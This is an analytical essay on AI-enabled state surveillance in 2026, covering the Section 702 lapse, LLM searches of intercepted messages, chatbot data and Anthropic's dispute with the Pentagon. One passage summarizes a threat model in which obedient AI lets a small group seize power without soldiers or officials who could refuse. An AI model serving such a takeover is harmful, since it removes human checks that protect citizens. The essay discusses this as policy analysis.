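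Collection continued after the lapse and can go on until March 17, 2027, because the court had reportedly approved a year's surveillance in March and existing orders stay in force until they expire. Until then, companies must still comply and keep their protection from lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Once the orders expire, the government would generally have to ask the court for a separate order for each target and show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, which it could hardly do for 350,000 people.

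Supporters of the program want to renew it before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has warned that it would otherwise be "a very different 702". One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups oppose this in a letter announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026). In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include the renewal. In early December, Section 702 was still lapsed and the reform act had not become law.

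The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. Defenders can reasonably say that the bureau has changed its practices. Goitein (2026), in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, replied that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the real number might be much higher.

A federal district court ruled in 2025 that these searches need a warrant, but the foreign intelligence court takes the opposite view, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published an argument that calling Section 702 "warrantless" is like calling a microwave oven "unlicensed", because the law requires no warrant. The comparison works better for collecting a foreigner's messages than for later searching them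 for information about an American.

A warrant rule would still be clumsy in some cases. Some of the FBI's searches are for victims, for instance, and being attacked by foreign hackers isn't probable cause to suspect someone of anything. The reform bill would allow searches without a warrant in emergencies, but that covers only some of these cases.

AI makes the rules on searches harder to apply. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using LLMs in this surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. If an FBI analyst types an American's name into the database, that is one search, which somebody has to approve and count. If the analyst instead asks an LLM who in the collected messages seems to be helping a foreign official, the answer may include 20 Americans whose names the analyst never typed. The LLM may have read thousands of people's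 messages to produce it. A count of typed names would miss most of what the LLM did, though a rule could require approval before an LLM reads any American's messages or names any American. EPIC says the government wants to use AI on both Section 702 data and data from brokers.

### Whether the surveillance works

Schneier and Cohn complain that the national security agencies have never published a full analysis of what mass surveillance costs and achieves, or shown that it stopped attacks the agencies could not have stopped without it. They make the same complaint about the police. They say that Flock, which runs license-plate cameras, counts a match in its database as a solved crime in the figures it publishes.

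The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to classified material, came closest to such an analysis. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Six months later, however, it credited Section 702 with helping to discover and disrupt specific terrorist plots.

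Both findings fit Schneier's 2006 argument about false alarms. The phone-records program collected data on nearly everybody, while agencies using Section 702 choose their targets before collecting. Schneier and Cohn's complaint about the phone records is therefore well supported, but they would be wrong to extend it to Section 702 as a whole. The board's reports don't fully account for Section 702's drawbacks, though.

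According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the board found in 2023 that agencies had not shown that searching for Americans, the practice Congress is arguing over, was nearly as valuable as the program overall. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. But that covers the whole program, and requiring a warrant to search for Americans would not change the collection on foreigners. The figure also does not measure how much of the briefing other sources could have supplied.

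There is even less evidence about purchased data. Patel spoke to the Senate of "valuable intelligence" but gave no cases or numbers. The government has gutted the board, which can no longer issue new critical reports to provide that evidence.

### Records that people must give the government

In 2025 the Trump administration began combining records the government already held. As Schneier wrote that September, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, took data from federal agencies, and the software company Palantir combined separate streams of government data into one system. The records he lists are tax returns, benefit payments, health records and the very personal forms people fill in to get a security clearance. The law requires people to provide most of this information.

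The data that governments collect themselves doesn't depend on an advertising business. If every app stopped tracking its users, the tax authorities would still know what people earn. Companies matter here because they supply the tools, as Microsoft did for Unit 8200. Schneier now points out that a year of someone's movements is a poor substitute for their tax return. He overstated the case in 2013 when he argued that agencies had little reason to compile their own files once corporate files were so detailed.

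Schneier also writes that a "techno-authoritarian regime" is different because companies share their data with the government, but his earlier work described the same sharing as ordinary American practice. He is more convincing when he says that past administrations largely followed the laws against combining federal databases and that the current one no longer seems to. Rules on data brokers would not help with that. Bloch-Wehba (2026) instead proposes, in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act*, extending the 1974 Privacy Act to cover more data and putting an independent body in charge of oversight.

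### Conversations with chatbots

Schneier predicted in December 2023 that advertisers would want people's conversations mined. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might see advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health or politics for this purpose. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and matched them to the subject of the conversation. It promised not to sell conversations to advertisers or let advertisers read them.

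Schneier's prediction was right, though the data comes from messages people type to a chatbot rather than conversations a smart speaker picks up. The difference may not matter much for mass spying. The company that runs the chatbot ordinarily has to be able to read a message to answer it, so end-to-end encryption like WhatsApp's doesn't keep the company out. The company usually stores the conversation too.

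In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Homeland Security investigators were looking for someone who ran child abuse websites and had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT. This was an ordinary targeted investigation, with a warrant and a single suspect.

A "reverse" search would be closer to what Schneier fears. The police would ask a company for everyone who had typed a certain kind of question into its chatbot, much as they asked Google for every phone near the credit union. Laperruque and Ringrose say *Chatrie* left the limits on such searches unsettled. They read the ruling as protecting highly sensitive data unless people shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it. Chatbot conversations are often very sensitive, but the government could argue that people want the company to use what they type, because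 otherwise they would get no answer. Users could reply that they wanted an answer from a machine and never meant the company's staff or the police to read the question.

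## What cheap analysis does to the balance of power, and who could limit it

Schneier worries about what officials could do with the results of such searches. In his 2023 essay on mass spying, he explains how to uncover an organization's structure by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for whoever passes them on. A government that can do this to a protest movement doesn't need to arrest thousands of marchers, because it can find the few organizers.

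If an official names a critic, an LLM could also cheaply search that person's records for offenses that would justify an arrest. In *The Eternal Value of Privacy* (2006), Schneier argued that anyone who watches a person for long enough will find something to arrest or blackmail them for. The officer who told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army finds its excuses for arrests in an archive of calls was describing much the same practice. Each prosecution may be lawful, since the offense may be real, but the abuse lies in choosing whose records to search.

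Punishing minor offenses may not require anyone to choose whom to pursue. In July 2026 Schneier and Jon Penney, a law professor, published *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, which predicts systems that notice when someone litters or jaywalks, add it to their official record and fine them immediately. Their main example is Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized him at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy. This is a single case, and it involved automatic shaming over a debt rather than a fine, but the hardest step, recognizing a stranger in a crowd, evidently worked.

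People who expect to be caught may also censor themselves, and Schneier argued in 2025 that false alarms need not weaken that effect. Schneier and Penney quote Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, who has said that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because of constant recording. They take this as a sign that social control is often the real aim. Oracle sells technology to governments, though, so the remark is better evidence of what vendors promise than of what governments want.

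### Why social change may need people who break rules

Schneier and Penney's most original claim is that when surveillance deters people from breaking a law, public opinion about what the law forbids is much less likely to change. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, they write, were once both illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to see them as moral before the law changed. For that to happen, some people had to break the law so that others could see how it turned out.

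Strict enforcement can also have the opposite effect. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. If the police had fined every American who ever smoked marijuana, the fines would have affected so many voters and politicians' children that Congress might have legalized it decades ago.

But that works only when a law affects many people or powerful ones, and when officials cannot choose whom to spare. Gay Americans were a small minority, and their legal history fits Schneier and Penney's account better. Police arrested Michael Hardwick in his Atlanta bedroom in 1982, and the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law in 1986. The Court struck such laws down in 2003, in a case that began when police arrested John Lawrence at home in Houston in 1998. By then the Court's membership had changed, but so had public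 opinion, partly because many more Americans knew someone who was openly gay.

Schneier and Penney overstate the harm when they write that progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance prevents such experiments. People can campaign against a law without breaking it, and they can look at places with different rules, as Americans could with Amsterdam.

### Whether surveillance makes people hold back

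Penney supplied some of the best-known evidence of a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful speech or action because they think someone may be watching. His paper *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) compares monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after the Snowden stories began in June 2013. Views had been rising, but they fell by at least a fifth soon after the stories began, and the longer trend turned downward too. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in several countries and found a smaller fall in searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

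Neither study can establish why any particular reader stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably increased interest in terrorism, so part of the fall on Wikipedia may have been interest returning to normal. Reading about car bombs is also very different from organizing a protest, so the findings may not apply to protest.

We can learn even less about AI from these studies. Readers in 2013 were reacting to news about the NSA, which had been collecting data for years without their noticing. A chilling effect depends more on what people believe about surveillance than on how well it works. A system that secretly read every message would have no such effect until people found out, and even a poor system could keep people from speaking if they feared it. Cheap analysis will therefore make people more cautious only if they know about it and think it concerns them. Many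 apparently don't, since they ask chatbots very private questions even though the companies that own them store the conversations.

Others may have stopped trying to protect their privacy, and they may not bother to censor themselves either. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, but 61% doubted that anything they tried would make a difference.

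In a short essay published in May 2026, also called *Chilling Effects*, Schneier and Penney blame fear of the Trump administration for the lack of protest on American campuses. They point to lawsuits, arrests, deportations and expulsions, but offer no survey of students, and they acknowledge reports that also attribute the lack of protest to apathy. Even if they are right, students may mainly fear punishments they have seen others receive. Surveillance helps a government choose whom to punish, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to the lack of protest.

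### Doing without people who might refuse

If AI does the listening, an agency needs fewer people who might object to the surveillance. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators now depend on others, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Those people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or leak it. AI systems that obeyed one leader would remove this check, and Davidson and his colleagues think a small group could then seize power even in an established democracy. They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, a much higher level of ability than summarizing phone calls requires.

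An agency that needs fewer people to run its surveillance gives fewer people the chance to expose it. Schneier comes close to this argument in his essays on AI surveillance but doesn't make it. He and Penney write that AI automates work that used to require human analysts, and that East Germany's network of human informers looks archaic by comparison. But he treats the analysts as an expense, not as people who might object. He could easily go further, because he learned about PRISM and MUSCULAR from documents a contractor had taken. Reporters likewise learned about Unit 8200's archive partly from Israeli intelligence sources.

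### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

A company that supplies the AI can also refuse to allow some uses, as Anthropic did in 2026. The US Department of Defense had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under contracts that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

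Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that month that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. But Yank-Jacobs cites reporting in *The Atlantic* that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyze data that could include Americans' movements, credit card transactions and Google searches. The two accounts can both be true, because the law on buying such records is unsettled. The Pentagon could analyze purchased data on millions of people and maintain that this was lawful and not "mass surveillance". Anthropic's clause might have prohibited this, but a clause allowing "any lawful use" would not.

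The day after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for classified systems. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

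Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views and also blocked Trump's ban, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

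On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

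Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As of late November, the court had not said whether it would. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the designation that the appeals court upheld is still in force.

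### Whether the limits should come from the Pentagon, the company or Congress

The Pentagon has a better case than its threats suggested. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, and nobody elected Amodei. A company that forbids a lawful use is making policy, and another company could just as easily forbid something most voters want. Sanders and Schneier concede much of this. They write that tanks and hand grenades come without ethical guardrails, and that the Pentagon can reasonably insist on AI that meets its needs.

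A promise to stay within the law depends on who decides what is lawful. Government lawyers treated the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records as lawful for years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized it. If something similar happened with AI, such a promise would protect people only after someone had discovered the surveillance and won in court.

Amodei's case for limits set by the company begins with the same gap. He does not oppose military AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In an interview, *Full interview Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Pentagon feud*, he says that the company accepted "98 or 99%" of the uses the department wanted. But he calls mass domestic surveillance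 "incompatible with democratic values", in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, and argues that where it is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. In a January essay he had made much the same argument about AI and spying as Schneier, but Amodei runs a company that sells the technology. If he can see how a customer might misuse it and Congress has not acted, he has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

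Amodei's limits protect Americans, but he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so a similar clause would not have protected the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored. A company can also change its terms, and Anthropic had already loosened others for national security customers before the dispute.

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Schneier think it is a mistake to rely on either side. A few days after the refusal, they argued that the leading models are nearly interchangeable, because users prefer the best model to the tenth best only about six times out of ten. The Pentagon had also deployed dozens of open-weight models. The parameters of these models are public, so a developer cannot easily take a model back from a customer who has a copy. One firm's refusal therefore does little to prevent AI surveillance, and people who object to such surveillance should press for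 a law against it.

They were largely right about the barrier. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the move was nearly complete. The switch still took the Pentagon more than half a year, so the models were harder to swap than users' preferences would suggest.

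Sanders and Schneier are less convincing when they call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing". They thought a reputation for ethics might be worth more to Anthropic than the contracts it lost. The company has since said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, although a company suing over its losses has a reason to overstate them. It has kept up its refusal through nine months of pressure. Its motives matter less than Sanders and Schneier's practical point, but a refusal can be useful even when it fails. This one exposed the Pentagon's demands to judges and the public, which a quiet agreement would not have done.

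### Whether the dispute counts against a partnership

If companies and the state protect each other's surveillance, it is odd that the Pentagon punished Anthropic so severely for refusing to help with it. This dispute was not the "role-playing" that Schneier saw in companies' quarrels with the government after Snowden. Other firms did not simply side with the Pentagon. TechNet and other technology trade groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

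But the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes close military ties with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had partnered with the surveillance company Palantir in 2024 and accepted a $200 million defense deal in 2025. Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Companies can hold back out of fear too, which is hard to detect because a firm that gives in quietly doesn't make the news.

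The dispute therefore counts against the idea that shared interests hold the partnership together. It supports a weaker claim, that the government can usually get what it wants from some company and can hurt one that refuses. It also involves a kind of help that Schneier's 2013 essays did not consider. The Pentagon wanted AI that could analyze data, rather than the data of Anthropic's users. It already collects a great deal of data, as the ACLU and CDT (2026) told the appeals court, and can buy more.

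### Schneier's remedies and his doubts about them

Schneier and Penney call for bans on facial recognition, limits on tracking people and keeping their data, and rules against the most invasive uses of AI. They also want to break up what they call "state/tech cartels". In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) also proposes making AI companies liable for their products' effects and building public AI as an alternative to corporate systems.

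Limits on keeping data fit Schneier's argument best, because AI cannot search conversations that nobody stored. A ban on facial recognition would have spared Lao Duan the billboard but would do nothing about the surveillance of phone calls. Liability might make companies choose their customers more carefully, though American courts already shield military contractors from some lawsuits over equipment built to government specifications.

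Breaking up the large companies could backfire. Sanders and Schneier argue that one firm's refusal fails because rivals are ready to replace it, and a breakup would create more rivals. Public AI has a related problem, since an agency that can use the government's own model doesn't need a supplier that could refuse. Public AI could still be worth building for schools or courts, but only with strict rules about which agencies may use it and for what.

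Schneier doesn't think AI must concentrate power. In *Rewiring Democracy*, he and Sanders describe how it could make running for office easier, help legislators rely less on lobbyists to write laws, and give people better access to the courts. He says all of this is already happening somewhere. He also hopes AI will make regulators enforce rules more fairly. That hope is in tension with his fear of machines that enforce every rule, although inspecting a factory is different from watching a pedestrian. AI could help protesters organize as well as help the police find them, but the police start with more data and can arrest people.

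Most of these remedies need a legislature to act, and Schneier doubts that one will. "As long as money controls politics, very little will get done," he writes. This weakens his case against relying on companies, because if Congress does not legislate, one firm's refusal may be the only limit available for a while. Money isn't the only obstacle, since Schneier argued in his 2013 essays that the government has its own reasons to keep the surveillance going.

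His doubt fits Congress, where the main surveillance reform bill is still pending, better than it fits local government. In 2019, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, and other American cities followed. Even Congress can end a surveillance power without passing a bill, as it may have done by letting Section 702 expire. If every new surveillance power had an expiry date, the people who wanted to keep it would have to get a bill through Congress.
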